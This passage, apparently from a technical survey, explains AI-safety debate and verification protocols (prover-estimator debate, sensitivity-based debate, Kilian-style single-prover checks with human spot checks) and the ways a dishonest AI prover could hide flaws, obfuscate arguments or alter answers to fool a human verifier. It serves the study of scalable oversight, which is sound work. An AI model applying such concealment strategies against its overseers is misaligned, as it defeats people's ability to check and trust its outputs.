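A commenter on the post asked why the copy wouldn't say "I don't know". An Alice who had chosen N's factors herself could answer questions about N but not about Bob's number, and a fresh copy would notice the difference. The reply agreed that the judge could count "I don't know" against her only if there were some proof that the two problems were equally hard, and said that nobody yet knew how to state that requirement in a useful form.

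## Prover-estimator debate and its successor: an honest side with slightly more computation

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out her whole argument. Recursive debate removes that requirement, but Bob may have to find a flaw that nobody can feasibly find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but has Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she can't do this reliably, so she gains almost nothing from her false claim.

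Bob's estimates can also hurt an honest Alice, so the protocol rewards her only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. A simpler successor protocol from 2026 relies on the same condition.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to locate one, and the programmer may not be able to either. The reviewer would lose in earlier recursive debates. In prover-estimator debate, he can say that each part is probably fine but the whole probably isn't.

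Before the first round, Alice answers the main question and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes". A computer draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw agrees with her. She also says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule that turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
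2. Bob says how likely each combination of answers is, which also gives a probability for each sub-claim.
3. The computer draws one combination with these probabilities, and the rule turns it into an answer to the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
4. If Alice called Bob's earlier probability for the claim too low, she receives the answer minus that probability. If she called it too high, she receives the probability minus the answer. If she called it about right, she receives nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
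5. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about this sub-claim.

Suppose Bob estimated a claim's probability at 30% and Alice said this was too low. If his estimates for the sub-claims then imply 80%, she gains 0.5 on average, because he has contradicted himself in the direction she predicted.

After d rounds of splitting, a person answers the remaining sub-claim, and this answer replaces the computer's draw. If the person needs part of a proof from Alice, a copy of her that hasn't seen any of the debate supplies it, so she can't adapt the proof to the path the debate has taken. The human answer counts in full, and each earlier round counts less than the next by a factor ρ, which depends on how easily errors in the sub-claims can change the conclusion.

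### Ten sub-claims and one hidden flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. His estimates correctly imply that the main claim is false.

Alice now has to pick a sub-claim and say whether Bob's 90% estimate is too low or too high. Nine times out of ten she picks a true sub-claim, for which 90% is too low by 0.1, and one time out of ten she picks the false one, for which it is too high by 0.9. If she always says "too low", her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she always says "too high".

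She earns something only if she knows more about the flaw than Bob's estimates reveal. If she knew which sub-claim was flawed, she could say "too high" about it and gain 0.9. If she could narrow it down to two of the ten, picking one of them would gain her 0.4 on average (0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1).

Splitting again doesn't help her. Suppose she divides the sub-claim she picked into ten more. Bob says there is a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 10% chance that exactly one is false. This agrees with the 90% he gave before, and each new sub-claim has a 99% chance of being true. If she still can't tell where the flaw is, her average gain is zero again. In earlier recursive debates, every split made it harder for Bob to reach the flaw. Here he can state his uncertainty at every level, so in the debate about N he would no longer have to find a factor.

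### Why an honest argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true claim. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Alice is right. Bob says the main claim is certainly false because exactly one of the ten is false, and each is equally likely to be false. His estimates are consistent with each other. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim. If he repeats this at every level, his error shrinks to a tenth with each split, and after five splits it is one in 100,000.

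Stability limits how well Bob can hide an error in this way. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each of his probabilities for the sub-claims leads to an error of at most ρε in the probability they imply for the conclusion. When all ten sub-claims must be true, ρ is 10.

The value of ρ is much lower in the earlier example of 99 papers, where a majority decides and 66 papers support the claim. Suppose Bob wants to imply a 60% chance that the claim fails. It fails only if at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support it after all. His probabilities for the 66 papers must therefore be off by an average of at least 17/66 of 60 points, or about 15 points, so at least one of them is off by that much. The error in the conclusion is at most about four times the largest error in the sub-claims, which makes ρ about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, Bob can imply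 that it is certain to fail while being only two points off on each of the 50, so ρ is 50.

The original version of the paper, from June 2025, used a stability condition that did not cover coordinated errors like these. It covered only estimates in which every conditional probability, meaning Bob's probability for one sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones, was nearly right. When Bob says that exactly one of ten true sub-claims is false, his probability for each one alone is only ten points off. But if the first nine come out true, he has to call the tenth certainly false, which is 100 points off.

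The original condition also required ρ to be below 1, so that the conclusion's error would always be smaller than the largest error in the sub-claims. This is impossible if Bob's errors can coincide. If he claims a 10% chance that all the sub-claims are false together, the conclusion is also ten points off. The corrected July 2026 version measures the error in each sub-claim's overall probability and allows ρ to be 1 or more.

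Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider stability a natural requirement for questions that involve uncertain evidence. Scientists who combine many studies often leave out one study at a time to see whether the result changes. An honest programmer can give her reviewer many tests that are convincing together, even if he doubts any single one.

Alice can also make an argument more stable by giving several pieces of evidence for each sub-claim and letting the majority decide. But this works only if the pieces are independent, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty dataset could all be wrong, and the majority would support a false claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could even tell if they are independent.

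### What truth and falsehood earn

The completeness theorem covers cases in which Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and every step is ρ-stable. Her honest strategy is to pick the sub-claim on which Bob is furthest from the truth and name the direction of his error. Whatever Bob does, and however much he computes:

Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096.

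Suppose Bob starts with a probability for the main question that is wrong by 40 points. He gains 0.4/4,096, or about 0.0001, by lowering Alice's chance of winning the small initial reward. If he then estimates the first sub-claims truthfully, he contradicts his opening probability and loses about 0.0004, because that round has a weight of 1/1,024. If he keeps his estimates consistent, one of them must still be at least ten points off after the first split, and each further split can reduce his error to no less than a quarter of its previous size. After five splits, the error is at least 0.4/1,024. The person's answer then exposes it at full weight, and he again loses about 0.0004. He gains nothing by waiting, because the weights grow as fast as his errors can shrink.

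The soundness theorem doesn't require stability. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob such that, on average over the questions:

Alice's expected reward < (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The designer chooses the tolerance η. In the example, an Alice who always tells the truth and has stable arguments earns at least 1/4,096, while one who is right on 90% of questions earns at most 0.9/4,096 + η. To reward the first more than the second, the designer has to set η below 1/40,960.

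Together, the theorems describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it as well as possible. Alice's best choice is to answer nearly all questions correctly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice. Researchers could also monitor Alice's average reward. If it stays below what honest answers would earn, training has not succeeded, perhaps because she doesn't know any stable arguments for her answers.

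### Building Bob out of Alice

In the example with ten sub-claims, Bob's estimates were easy to find because neither debater knew anything about where the flaw was. Usually Alice knows something about where it is, so Bob needs estimates she can't exploit, even though he may not be able to work out the true answers.

The proof uses computational indistinguishability, a standard idea in cryptography. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible test can tell their outputs apart with more than a tiny advantage over guessing. The outputs may have very different distributions, as long as detecting the difference would take too much computation.

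*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) applies this idea to predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each patient a probability of recovery. One list contains the patients and what actually happened to them. A second list contains the same patients, with outcomes simulated by tossing coins weighted by the forecaster's probabilities. The forecast passes if no test from a chosen family can tell the two lists apart. The forecaster can therefore pass without knowing who will recover, as long as the forecast has no errors that these tests can detect.

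In the debate, the sub-claims take the place of the patients, and tests built from Alice's own strategy try to detect Bob's errors. The proof constructs his estimates as follows:

1. Start by treating every combination of answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test that uses a few calls to Alice's strategy and can tell answers drawn from Bob's estimates from the correct ones.
3. If there is one, shift the estimates in the direction that the test reveals.
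4. Repeat until no such test is left.

Gradient descent guarantees that this ends after a limited number of corrections. Alice can then earn very little from Bob's errors. Calculating her reward takes only the question, the answers, Bob's estimates and a few calls to her strategy, so if she could earn a noticeable amount on average, the calculation would be a test that distinguishes his estimates from the truth.

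Bob's finished strategy is the uniform starting estimate followed by the list of corrections, each of which calls Alice. As a circuit, it has size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question, and any gate of the circuit may call Alice's strategy. The power of 2 appears because Bob has to handle every combination of answers, and there are 2^q of them. With two sub-claims per round, the factor q · 2^(3q) is 128. With ten, it is about 10.7 billion, or 84 million times larger.

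The tolerance η adds to this. With ten sub-claims, ρ = 4, d = 5 and η = 1/100,000, the formula gives about 3 × 10²¹ for each bit of the question, ignoring the constant that the O-notation omits. For the 99 papers, q · 2^(3q) alone is more than 10⁹¹. These are upper bounds, and a trained Bob might need far less. But he needs only slightly more computation than Alice in the theorist's sense, where q is a small constant and a polynomial factor counts as modest.

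Results about simulators suggest why Bob needs more computation than Alice. A 2009 theorem by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, described in *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), shows that a simulator of size O(s/ε²) can imitate any yes-or-no function, however complex, well enough that every test of size s has an advantage of at most ε in telling the two apart. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan also gave examples in which a smaller simulator fails. If a function is just too hard for the simulator to compute, a slightly larger test can compute it and detect the difference. The equivalent in a debate would be Alice working out the answer to a sub-claim when Bob can't.

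Dwork and Tankala got around these examples by letting the simulator's size depend on the function. Every function then has some "supersimulator" that fools tests much larger than itself. But in their example, the size at which this happens could be anywhere between n and n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which replaces the earlier paper, presents the same idea. This shows that a simulator need not always be larger than the tests, but the range of possible sizes is too wide to offer a practical way to make Bob smaller.

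### A subroutine that training has to replace

The reduction in Kilian's security proof also uses the dishonest party as a subroutine, but nobody has to run the reduction. Its existence is enough to contradict the assumption that collisions are hard to find.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob himself is the result of the construction, and the debate can't take place without him. But nobody can carry out the construction, because every correction compares his estimates with the correct answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows only that a suitable circuit exists, so training has to produce that circuit, or one as good, from the rewards alone, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

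Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. Kilian's verifier follows the same instructions against every dishonest prover with limited computation, but Bob tailors his corrections to one particular Alice. If she changes during training, his old estimates may contain errors that she can now detect.

On the other hand, the debate theorem doesn't assume that any problem is hard. If Alice can find a flaw, Bob's circuit can find it too by calling her, so in practice Bob must know whatever Alice knows. A commenter on the forum post asked what happens when she knows where the flaw is and he doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two share the same heuristics, as copies of one model would, and that it helps to let Bob see Alice's thoughts or context. He added that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways Bob can't counter.

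Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about people who systematically judge claims with a negative tone to be improbable. Alice could choose sub-claims on which a person's answers contradict each other, and Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the person or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that such biases are a big issue. They can make the answer wrong even if someone works through the entire argument without debate.

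### Picking sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces Bob's estimates with a calculation that he can actually carry out. It starts from the observation that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many positions of an input an algorithm has to read. The new protocol has these steps:

1. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't support her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
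2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her answers. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he has just calculated, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. After d levels, a person answers the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Bob's probabilities depend on sensitive blocks, which are sets of sub-claims where reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while keeping the sum in every sensitive block at least 1. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity. He picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

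Suppose Alice's claim is false. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Bob doesn't know which answers are wrong, but their combined weight is at least 1 and the total weight of all answers is at most ρ, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

For the 99 papers, any sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 that Alice counts as support. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others zero. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

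The weights can also be unequal. Suppose the claim requires both a majority of the 99 papers and that a certain dataset is genuine. Reversing the answer about the dataset alone would overturn the conclusion, so the dataset needs a weight of 1. The total weight rises to 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob checks the dataset with probability 17/83, or about 20%, and each of the 66 papers with probability 1/83, or about 1.2%.

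At every level, a false statement leads to another false statement with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice's original claim is false, she therefore loses after d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is one in 1,024. An honest Alice with suitable arguments never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate without risk to her. After about 4,700 debates, a false claim has at most a 1% chance of surviving.

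Each of these debates requires one human answer. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the complete argument contains 99⁵ claims at the lowest level, or about 9.5 billion. Doubly-efficient debate would need only a single human answer for this argument, but the debaters would have to write all of it out. The savings depend on the rule and on Alice's answers:

| How the conclusion follows | ρ | ρ⁵ | Lowest-level claims |
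|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | about 4 | about 1,000 | 9.5 billion |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | 50 | 312.5 million | 9.5 billion |
| All of 10 must be true | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

In the last row, random checking saves nothing.

The guarantee is also stronger than in prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question, not just on average over many, and even if Alice has unlimited computing power, so the soundness is statistical. Both honest strategies are dominant, meaning that neither depends on what the opponent does, and an honest Alice wins against every Bob. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, dominance makes training more stable and tractable.

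Bob now has to know only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not whether any of them is true. Similarly, a PCP verifier reads random positions without knowing where an error might be. Alice does have to know whether the sub-claims are true, because an honest Alice has to answer every one she proposes. A closely related robustness condition also appears in recent work with a single prover.

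### A limit for every such protocol

Fractional block sensitivity also measures how well a liar can hide an error. The liar chooses at random among the sensitive blocks, with probabilities that make each sub-claim wrong as rarely as possible. When ten sub-claims must all be true, the liar does best by making one of them false at random, so each is wrong one time in ten. In general, the liar can keep every sub-claim's chance of being wrong to at most 1/ρ. A standard theorem on linear programming shows that the best way of hiding errors and the best way of searching for them give the same ρ.

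*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses this to show that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The proof makes the judge's task as easy as possible. An honest Bob helps the judge, and both can see Alice's whole tree of sub-claims and question her as much as they like, but they can ask people only m questions. The proof assumes that every step in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the questions at the lowest level are different.

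If the judge and Bob ask m questions, there is a set of lowest-level questions whose answers, if reversed, would reverse the main conclusion, and the chance that any of the m questions falls in this set is at most m/ρ^d. Now suppose that in a second world people give the opposite answers to exactly the questions in the set, while Alice behaves as before. The correct conclusion is reversed, but the judge sees no difference unless one of the m questions falls in the set. The probability that the judge accepts Alice's claim therefore differs by at most m/ρ^d between the two worlds.

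A judge who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds must therefore ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is at least 1,004 questions, and the protocol uses roughly 4,700. The bound applies to each particular argument, so under these assumptions, better rules won't solve the problem for an honest Alice who knows only unstable arguments.

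Barnes and Christiano concluded informally in 2020 that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be enough to find a flaw. The new protocol makes that random search as efficient as it can be, and the lower bound shows how much searching is unavoidable.

### How much of the problem remains

Beth Barnes commented on the forum post soon after prover-estimator debate appeared. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Her main objection was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano gave in 2020.

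She had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated avoids being fooled, but also rejects many honest arguments. In prover-estimator debate, a programmer who hides unknown bugs in a giant function earns almost nothing, but so may a careful programmer whose giant function is correct.

Jacob Pfau, who had helped describe how debate might fit into a broader safety case, asked Barnes why she didn't see this as more progress. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that such arguments threaten only completeness, and he thought the result should matter to those people. He also wondered whether she was concerned that a small circuit for Bob might exist but have no practical use. Barnes replied that the unsolved examples were perhaps the key point.

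Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say in the post that they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes thought the honest side in her physics debates might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought exceptions were easy to find. One, which she credits to Christiano, is a system that has learned to translate without seeing any translated examples. It may get a sentence's meaning right without having a compact, stable argument for it that a person could follow.

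Barnes pointed out that the original stability condition, which required ρ to be below 1, rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that fails if any step is wrong. The corrected condition allows such a proof, but with q steps at each level its ρ is q, and checking it at random takes as much work as reading all of it.

Encoding the argument differently doesn't solve this either. Irving explained that one could turn any problem into questions about polynomials, as many PCPs do, and that this would always create plenty of independent evidence. But an honest Alice might not be able to answer these new questions. Irving therefore required an honest argument to be stable and compact, and to have sub-claims that Alice knows how to answer.

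Pfau proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test where stable arguments exist. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

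*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use the debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would work if every important question could be divided into these two kinds of claim, which is optimistic.

Barnes wants a protocol that accounts for what the debaters understand. A proof about primality tests is as fragile as Alice's argument about intervals, but a competent mathematician could quickly find any false step in it. A judge could safely trust a long, fragile argument if the debaters would have found any flaw in it.

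The lower bound does not rule this out, because it assumes that Bob can learn whether a sub-claim is true only by asking people. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lists as an open problem whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by exploiting the limits on her computation.

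## One AI instead of two: Kilian's protocol with human judgment

Debate protects the judge only if Bob plays well, but Kilian's verifier doesn't need an opponent for the prover. If an AI system could act as Kilian's prover, people could check its answers without training an honest opponent. The obstacle is human judgment, because a prover can write a PCP only for a computation in which every step follows a known rule. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) adapted Kilian's protocol to two settings where one prover is enough. In the first, the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. In the second, the black box that represents human judgment has an algebraic structure.

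### Human judgment has no circuit

To write a PCP, the prover first turns every step of the computation into an equation. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, an AND gate with inputs a and b has the output ab, and an OR gate has the output 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The PCP test checks random combinations of such equations. But if a step requires a person to judge whether a study has a clear flaw, no known equation connects the question to the answer.

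The prover could supply all the human answers as part of the witness. Kilian's protocol would then establish only that some set of answers leads the program to output "yes". In the caffeine review, a dishonest AI could claim that every study contradicting its conclusion has a clear flaw, and then correctly prove that the remaining studies support that conclusion.

Shamir's theorem, which shows that a single prover can establish any PSPACE claim, runs into the same problem. The proof turns the claim into polynomials over a finite field, such as the remainders modulo a large prime. The verifier tests these polynomials at random points, where a variable may equal 17 instead of 0 or 1. The formulas for AND and OR still give a value at such points, but a person can't give an answer there, because people judge questions written in bits and no question has 17 as a bit.

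*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers it implausible that anyone could adapt these methods to people, because that would require something like reading the code of human judgment. A neural network that imitates people does have a circuit, but a proof about that circuit shows only how the network would answer.

### Results that hold for any black box

A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can query the same black box, whatever that box contains. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The black box usually stands for human judgment, but can also stand for a database such as the web.

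The 2018 debate game meets this requirement. The judge decides whether there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1, and this statement makes sense even if H can query a person. Perfect play still determines whether it is true, and nobody has to represent the person as a polynomial. The opponent leads the judge to an error using only questions that a person can understand, whereas the verifier in Shamir's theorem relies on algebra to find the prover's error.

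The demand is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply when the verifier is itself a known program, such as one that checks formal proofs. It is also stricter than the problem requires. A result that relativises has to work even for a random black box, whose answer to one question reveals nothing about its answer to the next, whereas human answers to similar questions are usually related. A protocol could therefore fail for random black boxes and still work for people, but its designer would have to say which property of human judgment it uses.

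### When the verifier has to ask everything

For a random black box, no protocol with a single prover can save the verifier much work in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that for every time limit t, some computation of t steps has no argument in which the verifier asks substantially fewer than t questions. (The ROM is the random oracle model.)

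To see why, suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no queries to the black box and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Reversing any one answer changes the output. Now suppose the true number is odd and a dishonest prover claims it is even.

1. The prover picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and pretends that its answer is the opposite of the real one.
2. It then runs the honest prover's program without further changes.

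The prover now sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the altered answer were real, in which case the claim would be true and the verifier would accept. The verifier can detect the difference only by asking the altered question, and if it asks v of the 1,000 questions, it does so with probability v/1,000. To be right 99% of the time whether the claim is true or false, it must therefore ask at least 980 questions.

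The liar in this example never has to solve a hard problem. It does about as much computation as an honest prover, plus altering one answer. It could use a hash tree to commit to a list with one false entry, then honestly open every position of that list. Computational soundness therefore doesn't help. Barbara and colleagues prove their theorem even for interactive protocols that need to resist only efficient liars. Debate avoids the problem because an honest Bob who has run the program can point to the altered answer.

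A second theorem limits how short the prover's messages can be. Some claims say that there is a t-bit string w such that the black box answers 0 to about t questions about w. An honest prover can send w, which takes t bits. Barbara and colleagues prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer, even if the verifier may ask polynomially many questions. For t = 100, there are about 10³⁰ candidate strings but only about 10¹⁵ different 50-bit messages. Even across all these messages, the verifier would ask about only a tiny fraction of the candidates. A dishonest prover can pick a candidate at random and pretend that it has the required answers, because the verifier will almost certainly never ask about it.

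### Committing to the answers and checking a sample

A single wrong answer changes the output of the program that counts "yes" answers. Chen and colleagues instead consider ε-robust computations, whose output never changes when up to a small fraction ε of the black box's answers are altered. An altered answer may change the program's later questions, and therefore the answers it receives, but these resulting changes don't count toward ε.

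Their protocol combines Kilian's with a spot check:

1. The verifier picks a hash key and sends it.
2. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the black box with its answer. It builds a hash tree over the list and sends the root.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this root, and that the program, given the answers on the list, asks exactly the listed questions and outputs "yes".
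4. The verifier picks a few entries at random. The prover opens them, and a person answers each of the opened questions. The verifier accepts if every answer matches.

Step 3 works because the witness now includes the answers, which makes the rest of the computation an ordinary circuit. Step 4 ties those answers to real human judgment.

Chen and colleagues rely on knowledge soundness in step 3 for the same reason as the client who keeps only the hash of a database does. Collision resistance then ensures that the prover can open only entries from the list the extractor recovers.

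If the claim is false and the computation is 5%-robust, more than 5% of the answers on the list must be wrong. A random check therefore misses with probability below 95%, and 60 independent checks all miss with probability at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. With 90 checks, this bound is just under 1%. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks in their theorem. For ε = 5%, that is 40 checks, which all miss with probability at most about 13%. The number of checks depends only on ε, so it is the same for a list of a thousand answers or a million.

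An honest AI that makes occasional mistakes is also more likely to pass a spot check than to beat an opponent. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Alice whose 10,000 predictions were each 99.99% reliable would usually lose over a single mistake. With 60 random checks, she passes more than 99% of the time, and robustness ensures that her few mistakes don't affect the result. If each prediction is only 99% reliable, though, she passes just 55% of the time. The verifier would then have to tolerate a few mismatches, and ask more questions so that a dishonest AI still fails.

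### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people judge, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest adding redundancy where a task lacks it, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking several people protects against random mistakes but gives little protection against a prover who chooses where to lie. Suppose a program needs "yes" answers to all of 1,000 questions, and five people answer each one. The prover can change the result by altering three of the 5,000 entries in the list, all about the same question. That is 0.06% of the list, compared with 0.1% with one answer per question, so the repetition has made the program slightly less robust. Redundancy helps only if the final result doesn't depend on any small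 group of entries. Chen and colleagues' open problems include developing a formal theory of such redundancy and determining which realistic tasks are robust at all.

In the paper's opening example, a language model writes a long legal contract, and people want to know whether every passage is correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages and one of them contains a harmful clause, 60 random checks will miss it 94% of the time. Robert Moses's laws, with their few key phrases, would have passed most such tests. The task becomes robust only if a small share of bad passages is acceptable, which may be the case for a training label but rarely is for a contract someone is about to sign.

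Robustness is closely related to the fractional block sensitivity that governs the 2026 debate protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that an ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. In a list of ℓ answers, any set whose reversal changes the result must contain more than εℓ answers. If every answer has a weight of 1/(εℓ), each such set has a total weight above 1, and all the weights in the list add up to 1/ε. For a 5%-robust computation, the sensitivity is at most 20.

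The converse fails, because sensitivity allows unequal weights. In the earlier example of 99 papers and one crucial dataset, the sensitivity is only about 4.9, but the computation isn't even 1%-robust, because the dataset alone can overturn the claim. A verifier who picks one of the 100 answers uniformly at random has a one in a hundred chance of checking the dataset, while Bob, who weights his choice, has about a one in five chance.

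Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is robust on every input of a given length, whereas in the debate protocol Bob checks the sensitivity during the debate. A plain majority vote doesn't meet that assumption, because some questions will split the papers 50 to 49. Bob can still accept an argument with 66 supporting papers and reject one with 50, without knowing in advance which he will face.

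*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* nevertheless calls the two frameworks incomparable. Chen and colleagues need an explicit circuit that is fixed at the start and that the prover can run in full. In the debate protocol, Alice can invent her sub-claims as she goes, and nobody has to write out the complete argument.

### One question for a structured black box

The second setting replaces the robustness requirement with a condition on the black box. Chen and colleagues assume that its answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial O over a finite field, and that anyone can evaluate O at any point of the field. The verifier then needs to ask only one question, even if changing a single answer would change the result.

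The protocol uses a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes a whole polynomial and lets the prover open it later at any point.

1. The prover runs the computation and records its questions and answers. It finds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the successive questions. It also computes F(z) = O(G(z)), whose values at the same points are the answers.
2. It commits to G and F.
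3. It uses Kilian's protocol to show that the program outputs "yes" if its questions and answers are those given by G and F.
4. The verifier picks a random point u of the field. The prover opens G(u) and F(u), and the verifier asks the black box for O(G(u)) and compares it with F(u).

If the prover has changed even one answer, F and O(G) are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most m agree at no more than m points, where m is the number of gates in the program multiplied by the degree of O. With a million gates (about 2²⁰), a degree of 2¹⁰ and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the two agree at a random point with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁸. A PCP spreads an error through a string in much the same way, but here the polynomial structure of the black box itself spreads the error.

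This also explains why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. The liar in its proof reverses only one answer. Two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere, so changing one answer can't produce another low-degree polynomial. Barbara and colleagues note that earlier work built succinct arguments for random low-degree oracles under cryptographic assumptions. They leave open whether statistical soundness is possible for these oracles.

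The protocol doesn't fit human judgment, because G(u) is almost never a question that the program asked, or one that makes sense to a person. Chen and colleagues suggest using it for databases, since you can turn any table into a low-degree polynomial by filling in values between its entries. But someone the verifier trusts has to compute the polynomial at G(u), which in general means reading the whole table. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

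### Statistical soundness for robust computations

Both protocols so far rely on cryptography. The first needs collision resistance, and the second also assumes that the short integer solution problem, a problem about lattices, is hard. Chen and colleagues give two other protocols, for robust computations, that are secure against a liar with unlimited computing power.

Their main tool is the doubly-efficient interactive proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, a way of delegating an ordinary computation with statistical soundness. It treats the computation as a circuit with D layers of gates. The prover begins with a claim about the output. The verifier then uses random challenges to turn each claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input is left, which the verifier checks itself. The verifier's work grows with D and with the length n of the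 input, but only slightly with the total number of gates, so checking a circuit with a billion gates in a hundred layers takes little work. The prover runs in polynomial time, and the protocol doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute.

A robust computation with human answers needs a replacement for the hash tree. Suppose first that no question depends on an earlier answer. The input then determines all the questions and people determine all the answers, so the correct list of answers is fixed before the conversation starts and the liar can't change it. Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every acceptable one. When the claim is false, robustness guarantees that the correct list is far from every list that would make the program output "yes".

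The verifier still has to get the few entries from the prover, who may lie about them. People check the answers, and the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum confirms that the program asks those questions.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, a liar can influence the rest of the list by altering an early answer. The prover therefore first sends a checksum for each of the d levels of questions. Questions in each level depend only on answers from earlier levels. The checksums come from an error-correcting code. Two different lists that are both close to the correct one always have different checksums, so even a liar with unlimited computing power can't switch between them. The parties then run a proof of proximity for each level.

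These checksums are much longer than a hash because their length grows with εℓ, the number of errors they have to cover. The verifier's running time contains a similar term, εℓD. For a million questions, 100 layers and ε = 5%, this term is five million, so the verifier takes more steps than the program has questions, even though people answer only a few of those questions. The verifier can choose a smaller ε, since a computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%. With ε = 0.01%, the term falls to 10,000, but the number of human answers rises to around 10,000. Computer time is usually much cheaper than human attention, so ε = 5% is probably better.

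### Rewinding the prover

*How to Avoid Debate* uses commitments and checksums because the verifier can't otherwise stop the prover from adapting its answers. Whoever runs an AI model can instead return it to an earlier state, as the discussion of cross-examination explained. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier do this to the prover.

Their prover computes a long encoded record of the computation but doesn't send it. To read a position, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after computing the record and asks for that position alone. It restores the prover again before asking for the next one. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the prover can do no better than if it had written down a fixed string.

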